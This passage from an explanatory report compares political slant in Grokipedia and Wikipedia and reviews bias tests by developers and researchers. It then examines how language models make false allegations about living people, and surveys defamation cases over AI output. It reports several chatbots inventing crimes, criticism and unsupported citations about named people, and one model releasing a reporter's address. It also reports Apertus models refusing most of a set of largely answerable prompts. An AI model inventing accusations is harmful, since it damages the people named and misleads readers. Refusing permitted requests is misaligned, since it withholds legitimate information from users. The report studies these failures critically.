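The nine scales together explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings (including differences between judges) but only 6% in Wikipedia's. This suggests that a politician's ideology has more influence on a Grokipedia biography than on a Wikipedia one, because judges who simply mistook ordinary coverage of right-wing politicians for praise should have made the same mistake on Wikipedia. The judges also found a small tilt toward socially liberal politicians on Wikipedia, which gives some support to its critics.

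The results for Grokipedia only partly agree with those of Koch and Posztos, who suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. If it did, socially liberal politicians should also have received more favorable biographies. Both studies could be right, because they covered different people and measured different things. For example, an article can use liberals' vocabulary and still portray a liberal minister unfavorably.

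No human readers checked the judges' ratings, so we know that four models rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia on politicians, but not whether informed people would agree.

### Swapping the countries in a scenario

Another method tests a language model instead of an encyclopedia, by comparing its answers to two prompts that are identical except that the sides are swapped. If the facts are the same, a fair model should treat both sides the same, so nobody has to decide the correct answer in advance.

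In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) applied this method to international conflicts. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios in which one country's forces commit war crimes or other violations of the law against another country. The scenarios are set in the future, in places with generic names like "Eastville". Each pair of prompts swaps the attacker and the victim, so that Russia attacks Ukraine in one version, for instance, and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. The model has to classify the crime, rate how serious it is, defend the attacker, or argue the victim's case.

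They tested seven models that anyone can download, with 800 pairs of prompts each, or 5,600 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored five kinds of difference from 0 to 3:

- loaded wording
- how serious the harm sounds
- the depth of the arguments
- the legal standards applied
- who gets the blame

The total for a pair can therefore be anything from 0 to 15.

Two long answers will always differ somewhat, even if the model has no preference. To allow for this, Abboud and colleagues included control pairs with invented countries or with countries that have no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. In another check, they changed only the wording of the opening sentence. Swapping countries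 in conflict or tension made a difference 1.24 points larger than this rewording did, while swapping control countries made one 0.57 points larger.

China and Taiwan had the highest average score, followed closely by Russia and Ukraine. Part of the unevenness came from models rejecting a scenario as false for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5 122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. When Abboud and colleagues left out pairs with rejected premises, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. A model may rate one country's attack as less plausible because of what it has learned about the world, which isn't necessarily favoritism toward that country.

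The study checked its judge unusually well. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores at least 1.5 points higher but ranked the models in nearly the same order. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names and had the judges score a sample again, Claude's scores barely changed, so Claude's own opinion of Russia or Taiwan can't explain much of the result. Two people who scored 50 pairs agreed with each other more than with either judge, although Claude came fairly close to them on pairs chosen at random.

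A low score means a model is consistent, but it may be consistently unhelpful or wrong. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest score for countries in conflict or tension, at 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. A model that misread the law in the same way for every country would also get a low score.

### The developers' own tests

AI companies use similar methods to test their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a set of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American political topics. The prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of work from opposite sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A model grades the answers on three measures:

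- Even-handedness is whether both answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals is whether the model declines the request.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. It also says it couldn't configure all the models the same way. For example, it ran GPT-5 and Gemini without the standing instructions that Claude, Grok and Llama had.

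Even-handedness scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The higher score came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user, which are unlike encyclopedia writing.

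Anthropic published *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) in October. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, the post reports 99% even-handedness for three newer models but doesn't give the number of prompt pairs or identify what graded them. In the site's own test, a judge from another company rated Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That result is consistent with a high score, but the test is too small to confirm 99%.

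A Claude model graded the main results in both of Anthropic's evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Higher agreement between models doesn't show that they are more accurate than people, because models may share blind spots. The two models differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

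The scores for opposing perspectives may be the most informative ones for a reference work, because an encyclopedia's reader sees only one article. A model can score perfectly on even-handedness by writing an equally one-sided essay for each party, but a reader would have to compare both essays to see that the model is fair. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs but acknowledged the other side in only 46% of its answers.

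OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer separately for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
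- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, with liberal ones having a larger effect than conservative ones. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, so it could have missed faults that it also makes.

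OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That number is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's analysis of a week of conversations, about 5.75% of American conversations in its Claude app touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT and the overall rate were just under 0.01%, as many as one in 600 political responses could be biased. OpenAI's test also excludes web search, so it can't detect a slant that comes from retrieved sources.

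### When equal treatment conflicts with due weight

Mirrored prompts work well in *Poli-Bias* because the researchers invented the facts and made them identical for both sides. In real disputes, one side often has better evidence.

Specialists have examined and rejected the engineer's theory that the dam will cause earthquakes. Suppose one user asks a model for the evidence for the theory and another asks for the evidence against it. A well-informed model might give the first user one paragraph explaining the theory and why specialists rejected it, and give the second user four paragraphs on the specialists' findings. A grader looking for similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers would mark the model down. If the model wrote four paragraphs for each user, it would look more even-handed, but it would have to pad the case for the theory or present weak evidence as strong.

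The problem is worse if an editor combines the two equal answers into one article. Suppose reliable sources give the theory 5% of their coverage of the earthquake risk. The combined article would give it 50%, so by the measure used earlier, the article's distance from due weight would be 0.45. Combining the unequal answers would give the theory at most 20% of the article, so the distance would be no more than 0.15.

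Equal treatment is a better standard when a dispute is mainly about values, such as whether a town should give up farmland to reduce flood risk. It also suits requests for persuasion, because the user knows that the result will be one-sided. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask for persuasion, and its list of ideal behaviors separately requires factual accuracy. But the test also includes requests to evaluate the evidence for a position. A perfect score on those requests is desirable only if the evidence on both sides is about equally strong.

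OpenAI's definition partly avoids this conflict because it requires balanced coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints. But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and its own leanings can affect that decision.

Some evidence suggests that models can be too balanced. Fisher and colleagues asked four models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided in advance that a direct answer was the right response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. GPT-4o also labeled the answers, including its own, and its labels matched human labels only about 75% of the time. The researchers' choice of the right response is a political judgment, though one that many governments have endorsed.

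The same conflict can arise over a single word. Johnson and colleagues point out that calling someone a dictator may be biased in one context but accurately reflect reliable sources in another. A test that swapped two rulers' names would penalize a model for calling only one of them a dictator, even if only one had abolished elections.

A test for reference works could keep the mirrored prompts but have the grader compare each answer with what reliable sources say about that side, rather than with the other answer. The grader would accept a short answer about the earthquake theory and a long one about the findings against it, but would object if the short answer left out the engineer's main argument. To limit the effect of the grader's leanings, researchers could hide the names of the people and parties, as Abboud and colleagues did with countries. Hiding names wouldn't settle which sources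 to use, so the researchers would have to publish their list and show how the scores change when critics substitute their own.

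## How models come to make false allegations about living people

Hiding people's names can make a test for slant fairer, but it would also hide false accusations against real people, which are among the worst things a model can write. The mayor could lose his job over the sentence about the bribe in the dam article, and even a model with no slant could have written that sentence.

An unsourced allegation is a claim of crime or serious misconduct by a named person that no reliable source supports. Adding a footnote doesn't change this if the page behind it is unreliable or never makes the accusation. A biography of the mayor could also contain other faults, which need different remedies:

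| What the biography contains | Fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "He took a bribe from the contractor," which no reliable source has reported | Unsourced allegation | Remove it at once |
| "He was born in 1961," when the year was 1963 | Harmless error | Correct the year |
| "He is the worst mayor the town has ever had" | Opinion stated as fact | Attribute it to a significant critic or cut it |
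| An accurate account of a parking fine that fills half the page | Undue weight | Shorten it or cut it |

A harsh opinion can turn into an allegation partway through an answer. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes chatbots' hostile answers about Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who had written a widely read article about a disturbing conversation with a Microsoft chatbot. The answer from Google's Gemini included the opinion that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis", which readers can reject. The answer from Meta's Llama 3 included the claim that he had manipulated the chatbot with tactics such as flattery and threats. Because this is a claim about what he did, it needs a source, and Krueger and Osler note that the chatbots' answers included no proof.

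### Wikipedia's rule on living people

In May 2005, an anonymous contributor wrote a Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The contributor falsely claimed that Seigenthaler had once been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim stayed up for about four months. Seigenthaler described the experience in *USA Today* that November, and the contributor later said the biography had been a joke on a colleague. In December, the English Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles, and its editors began a policy on biographies of living people.

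Under that policy, contentious material about a living person needs an inline citation, attached to the claim itself, to a reliable source. If the source is missing or poor, editors should remove the material immediately, without discussing it first. The rule applies to every page on the site, whether the material is favorable or unfavorable. Editors leave out an allegation against a public figure unless they can find several reliable sources for it. For anyone else, they must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless a court has convicted the person.

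The rule depends on whether an accusation is sourced, not whether it is true, because editors can check a source but can't investigate a bribe. If they kept every accusation that nobody had disproved, the mayor would have to prove that he had never taken a bribe, which is nearly impossible.

Requiring reliable sources for accusations keeps out true ones that no reliable outlet has published, which is acceptable for an encyclopedia because its job isn't to break news. It also lets in false accusations when a normally careful newspaper makes a mistake. Attribution reduces this problem, since "The newspaper reported that the police were investigating the mayor" remains true even if the police later clear him.

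Likewise, a model can't find out whether the mayor took a bribe, but it can open a cited page and check whether the accusation appears there before publishing it. The cases below show several ways a model can go wrong when neither it nor anyone else checks.

### Two people with one name

One of Grokipedia's two entries on Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, credits him with 19 years in minor league baseball and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970. It then describes him studying at Arizona State University, switching to journalism and winning a Pulitzer Prize. The baseball career belonged to another man, Marion "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002.

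A name is often the main connection between pages about a person. A search for "Bill Adair" can find pages about two men, one who died in 2002 and one who teaches at Duke University. A model that treats them as one person will combine the pages into one smooth biography. Each sentence may be true of one of the men and have a genuine citation, so checking the sentences one at a time might not reveal the error. Checking the dates would, because a man who died in 2002 can't be teaching now.

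This merger made Adair seem more athletic than he was, which did him little harm. But suppose a dentist shares a name with a convicted fraudster, and 98 of the 100 pages that mention the name are about the fraudster. A model that merged the two would write a well-cited biography in which the dentist has a criminal record. The person with less published about them is at greater risk of harm because most of the entry would describe the other person's life.

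### Reporters and the crimes they cover

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered criminal trials for years. In 2024, he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would describe his culture blog, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a man who cheated widows. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that Copilot had applied to him descriptions of defendants in trials he had reported on. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number.

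Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that a model associated Bernklau's name most strongly with words for crimes because the name had appeared for years beside articles about abuse, violence and fraud. Thorne based this explanation on how language models work and didn't test it. Copilot can also search the web, so it may have found one of the court reports and mistaken the author's name for the defendant's.

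Either way, the model mistakes a name that appears near a crime for the name of the person who committed it. The same could happen to judges and lawyers, as heise online points out, and to a criminologist or a historian of a massacre. Newer models are better at working out who did what in a text, which probably makes this error less common when they are given the text. This ability helps less when they write from memory.

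The accusations were also hard to remove. They disappeared for a few days after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, then came back. Microsoft later gave Copilot a fixed reply to questions about the case, saying that Bernklau is not guilty of any of the accusations. A fixed reply does not protect other court reporters whose cases are not yet known.

### Invented roles in real events

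DiResta used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. Grokipedia's original entry on her contained two false claims about the group's work, and they had different causes.

The first was that the group had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 American election. Grok repeated an existing claim without judging its source properly. DiResta traces the claim to a critic of her work, and another writer had included it in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress. A citation to the testimony would look official, but Congress doesn't check the facts in the statements it receives.

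The second claim was that the group had played a part in Twitter's decisions about a news story on a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of Joe Biden. The group had played no part, and DiResta says even the testimony didn't claim that it had. Another part of the testimony did complain about the treatment of the laptop story, and she thinks Grok connected the two subjects because they appeared in one document. That would be the AI equivalent of the synthesis that Wikipedia forbids. About two weeks after she reported both claims, Grok corrected them.

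A model can also falsely say that someone is involved in a real court case, as ChatGPT did when it described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement.

Models sometimes name the right people but reverse their roles. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage examines the criticisms in his own Grokipedia entry. In 2020, he had pointed out errors in a series of articles in the conservative magazine *National Review*, and their author conceded and corrected the main one. The entry instead had the magazine criticizing Savage, over an article he never wrote. It also said that the *Washington Examiner* had demanded a retraction from him, when he had demanded one from the *Examiner*.

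Savage found the basic facts about his life accurate, including minor details that Wikipedia lacked. The fabricated claims were in the political material, such as a section headed "Controversies and Criticism". He thinks Grok's instructions require it to include conservative criticism of whatever it writes about, and that it makes some up when it can't find enough. He infers this from the pattern of errors and has not seen the instructions. The heading alone could also have led Grok to invent criticism, since it had to put something under it.

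### Questions that presuppose guilt

A user can supply the accusation without meaning to. The question "Why did the contractor's rival sue the mayor?" assumes there was a lawsuit. If there was none, a model that answers as if there was one has to invent a reason for it. As with other leading prompts, the model is still responsible for stating the premise as fact. The user may have misremembered a headline, and the answer then appears to confirm the mistake.

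The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, tested for false allegations about living people before they released version 1.5. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, the testers used a two-stage prompt to get the model to describe a lawsuit that never happened. In the other, they checked whether the model would write about a private person in enough detail to identify them while getting their life story wrong. They ran both kinds in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian, written in Cyrillic, to represent languages with little training data.

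The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. They usually refused to answer questions about private people. When they did answer, they added a disclaimer or kept the text too vague for a reader to connect it with a real person. The results varied a lot with the language and the name. Xu and colleagues consider this an improvement on other common open models, but they give no rates and don't say how many names they tried.

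The exception for Serbian is probably not a fluke, because when the testers asked questions that assumed a piece of dangerous health advice was correct, the models warned against the advice in every language but Serbian. A model may learn to challenge false premises mainly in the languages that dominate its post-training, which would leave people who live where other languages are spoken with less protection.

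General caution may also explain part of the good result. On a set of difficult prompts, many of which a model could safely answer, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% at the end. The larger one went from 2.9% to 67.6%. A model that refuses this often will make few false allegations, but it will also withhold many true and harmless facts. The author of an encyclopedia can't refuse to write most of its biographies, so the test is weak evidence of how well such a model would do that job.

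### Real citations that don't support the claim

Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was copied from Wikipedia's, with an added sentence saying that her father died in May 2021. Tuquero followed the citation and found a 2017 *Vice* ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The ranking doesn't mention his death, and he was still alive when it was published.

The sentence contains no accusation and may well be true, but it fails Wikipedia's standard because a reader who follows the footnote finds nothing that helps them judge whether to believe it. With the same footnote, a claim that he was convicted of theft in 2021 would have looked just as well supported.

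This kind of error can happen when a model writes a sentence first and then attaches whichever page on the subject seems closest. A page about Feist's songs is a good match for an article about Feist, but not for a sentence about her father. Comparing dates would have caught the error.

Savage's entry contains errors that are harder to detect, because the cited pages do concern the disputes. The footnote for *National Review*'s supposed criticism leads to the article in which its writer conceded the error to Savage. To show that one of Savage's books was politically biased, Grokipedia cited a blog post by a law professor who wanted the book to say more about military lawyers. The professor did call the book a polemic, but also wrote that leaving those lawyers out did not make Savage biased against them. A program that checked only whether the post mentioned Savage, the book and bias would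 have accepted the citation, and someone has to read the post to see that it doesn't support the claim.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why models make things up. The explanation applies especially to people about whom little has been published. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as how to spell a plural, but other facts are arbitrary. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that hasn't read the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

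They estimate how often this will happen. Suppose a model's training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses those 200 to estimate what the data are missing. Because they make up a fifth of the statements, about a fifth of any further statements from the same source should be about people who haven't appeared yet.

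Pretraining teaches the model to imitate the source of its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays the model writes will belong to people whose birthdays it never saw. Nearly all of those will be false, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The share of facts that appear only once is thus a rough minimum for the share that the model gets wrong, even if every statement in the training data is true.

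Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognizing them. They mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and count the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The fraction is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of possible false ones, which is about 1/364 for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and is usually small after pretraining. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements and δ is 0.01, at least 18.7% of what it writes will be wrong.

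The argument applies to some kinds of invention more than others. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They suggested that half of all posts about small everyday events might appear only once, so a model would invent about half of the events it described. But they expected few titles of published articles to be missing from the data, so the argument doesn't imply that a model must invent references. The nonexistent articles in Savage's entry need another explanation, such as pressure to fill a section.

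The argument also doesn't explain why an invented detail would be a crime. The bound assumes that the statements missing from the data are all about equally likely to be true, although *Innovation* (2026), which extends this work, describes a version that lets the likelihood vary within limits. Accusations fit that assumption poorly, because most people have never been on trial. A model can learn this, so it should seldom guess that a stranger has a conviction. The guess becomes likely when the context points to crime, such as a court report with the person's name on it or a question about a lawsuit.

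Post-training could teach models to say they don't know, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure gains by guessing. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. They want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few tests for hallucination won't offset the incentive to guess on all the others.

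### When a name is familiar

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, decides whether to answer a question about a person. The researchers searched for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognizable ideas. They could then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the answer changed.

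When the model acts as an assistant, a group of features that is active by default pushes it toward declining to answer. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to well-known people suppress this group, and the model answers basketball. If a user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the group and the model declines. Lindsey and colleagues then artificially activated the features for well-known people in the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport seemingly at random.

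The same failure can happen without researchers interfering with the model. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features for a familiar name were weakly active and had partly suppressed the features for declining to answer. When the researchers turned the familiar-name features down far enough, the model declined. It also declined, without this change, when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the problem as recognizing a name without knowing anything else about the person.

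This is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not make the model decline. Their methods satisfactorily explain the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also studied only one model, and newer ones may work differently.

If the account is roughly right, the people most at risk are those whose names appear often in the training data but whose lives are seldom described there, such as a local mayor, a doctor or a reporter with thousands of bylines. The model tends to decline questions about unfamiliar names, and the data repeats the facts about celebrities many times. Bernklau fits the at-risk group well, though nobody has examined what happened inside Copilot.

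Models can also fail to decline when asked about people who are unfamiliar to them. ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, a murderer. A model may answer because the person shares a name with someone more familiar, or because the question is in a language in which it seldom declines. An encyclopedia may also ask its model for a full article on everyone in a list, which makes it harder for the model to decline. Retrieval helps if it finds a good page about the right person. But if someone has only two pages online and one is mistaken, half the evidence is wrong, and few readers will know enough to notice the error.

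### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have published a rate of false allegations about living people for 2026 models. The nearest figures are for older models and cover errors of every kind, so a wrong answer about someone's job counts as much as a false accusation. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks models for publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, the company reported that o3 gave false information on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%.

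Adair counted the errors in Grokipedia's other entry on him, which covers only the journalist. He found 32 in about 5,600 words, or one every 175 words, although the entry was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's article on him had none in 700 words. Only seven of the 32 errors seemed to be entirely made up, including a claim that he had won an award from Manhattan College. If other entries are similar, most errors about people are distortions of real information, and checking only for invented claims would miss them.

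The accounts by Adair, DiResta and Savage are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people with accurate entries seldom write about them. All three are also journalists or researchers with an audience. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage reports that Grok removed most of the false claims about him after a reader of his first article proposed an experiment. A person without an audience would probably not have received that suggestion.

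A random sample of biographies would give a better estimate, but it would have to be large. If one Grokipedia article in 10,000 contained a false accusation, about 560 of the more than 5.6 million articles on the site in early 2026 would have one. A reviewer would have to check about 30,000 articles to have a 95% chance of finding one of them.

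## Who answers for a false allegation

Even if a false accusation appears in only one article in 10,000, the person accused will want to know who is responsible. The usual remedy is a defamation lawsuit. Judges developed defamation law for people who choose their words, so it is unclear how some of its rules apply to a sentence a model generated.

The rules differ between American states, but someone who sues usually has to prove four things:

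- The defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage the plaintiff's reputation.
- The defendant published it, which means communicating it to at least one other person.
- The defendant was at fault.
- The statement caused harm. Some states presume this for very serious accusations.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Public figures, and officials such as the mayor in the dam example, have to prove with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it has little to do with spite.

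| Case | Output in dispute | Decision | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 19, 2025 | Closed |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Google's AI tools allegedly accused the activist Robby Starbuck of sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 24, 2026 | No finding on the facts |
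| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | Google's AI Overviews allegedly said the author James Keene was serving a life sentence | Judge let most of the claim proceed, September 14, 2026 | Amended complaint filed October 14; no finding on the facts |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | AI Overviews linked the companies with scams | Interim injunction against Google, May 28, 2026 | Google said it would appeal |
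| Complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen (Norway) | ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons | None published | Apparently still open |

The Starbuck and Keene rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the claim could succeed. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge wrote that she was not agreeing with any of Starbuck's allegations (Adams, 2026).

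### Statements of fact and disclaimers

AI companies argue that reasonable readers who have seen a disclaimer don't take a chatbot's answers as fact. AEI, a free-market think tank, explains the principle with the preacher Jerry Falwell's libel suit over a crude parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the parody. OpenAI made a similar argument about the "prominent warnings and disclaimers" on ChatGPT.

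The facts in Walters suited this argument unusually well. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, and produced the false accusation against Walters only after more questions. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the real complaint, and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

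The court ruled that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as fact. That wording limits the decision, since few people who look up a stranger have the original documents. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out in *Defamation in the AI Era* that the ruling leaves open what happens when a user doesn't know that a statement is invented.

A more basic weakness of disclaimers is that they warn the reader but do nothing for the person accused. A newspaper that printed "some of these stories may be wrong" on its front page would not expect to escape every libel suit. The law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog covered the judgment in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that if disclaimers were enough to prevent liability, bringing such cases would be pointless.

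Google had less success with its disclaimers in Keene. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that didn't say so. The model may have confused him with Hall, as Copilot confused a court reporter with the defendants he wrote about.

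Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling. Google argued that a notice warned users that overviews "may include mistakes", and that anyone could have found the error by opening the Wikipedia link. Judge Thomas Durkin didn't consider the notice because the two sides disagreed about whether it had appeared. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and hadn't seen the notice. Durkin rejected the argument about the link, reasoning that a citation makes readers think the overview summarizes the cited page, so many won't open it.

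Durkin distinguished the case from Walters because someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts and hasn't chosen to consult a chatbot. His reasoning about citations is persuasive, since a footnote would serve little purpose if readers had to assume it might not support the sentence. But he left open the possibility that a disclaimer could matter, and Google can make the argument again if it proves that users saw one.

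Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers, because nothing before her showed their wording or which users had seen them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed a false statement. A plaintiff there could therefore succeed even if the reader, like Riehl, was suspicious from the start.

### Who publishes the output

Early in the Walters case, OpenAI argued that it had not published ChatGPT's statements. The court let the case continue and later decided it on other grounds.

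OpenAI's position has some merit, since a user wrote the prompt, only that user received the answer, and the user could choose whether to repeat it. But publication doesn't require a large audience. Quinn Emanuel notes that if the law treats the AI company as the speaker, delivering an answer to a single user may be enough. It is also hard to attribute an accusation to the user if the prompt contained nothing like it.

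The prompt matters more when the plaintiff or someone acting for them wrote it. Google's spokesperson said in response to Starbuck's lawsuit that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Starbuck therefore has to show that other people received the statements. He alleges that two people asked him about accusations they had seen, and that his children and colleagues also received false statements.

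Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling its AI unreliable while relying on its output. Adams accepted the allegation for now because it was possible that the AI kept such a count. The statement is weak evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations and the figure may well be another fabrication. Adams warned that Starbuck may have difficulty proving publication later.

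A German court gave a firmer answer in LG München I (2026), a case brought by two publishing companies in Munich. When someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", an AI Overview linked the company to fraudulent practices and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested that search. The companies said the AI had confused them with unrelated firms that a law office had warned about.

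Google argued that its overviews only display information from other websites, so it would be liable only if it failed to act after being told about an obvious violation. Google also produced real customer complaints about the publishers. The court nevertheless banned most of the disputed statements, holding that the overviews were Google's "own content", according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Ordinary search results show links and excerpts, but these overviews summarized the material in new words and answered the implied question with "Yes".

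Google therefore couldn't use the protection that European law gives companies that host other people's content. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the American lawsuit as raising new issues that the judge has yet to decide, whereas the Munich court has already decided who is responsible for the text. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

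The German order is narrower than a successful American lawsuit would be. It bars Google from making the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. German law also didn't require the companies to prove fault for this kind of injunction. Security Management reports that Google planned to appeal.

### Fault when nobody chose the words

Courts look for fault in people rather than in the model. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the company's knowledge matters, not what its AI "knew". To prove actual malice, Adams wrote, a plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, not just that the organization as a whole had the relevant information.

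Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a product it knew would make things up. His lawyers quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth", according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

The Georgia court replied that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence. If it were, OpenAI would be liable for every false statement no matter how careful it had been, and no company could operate a large language model. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading".

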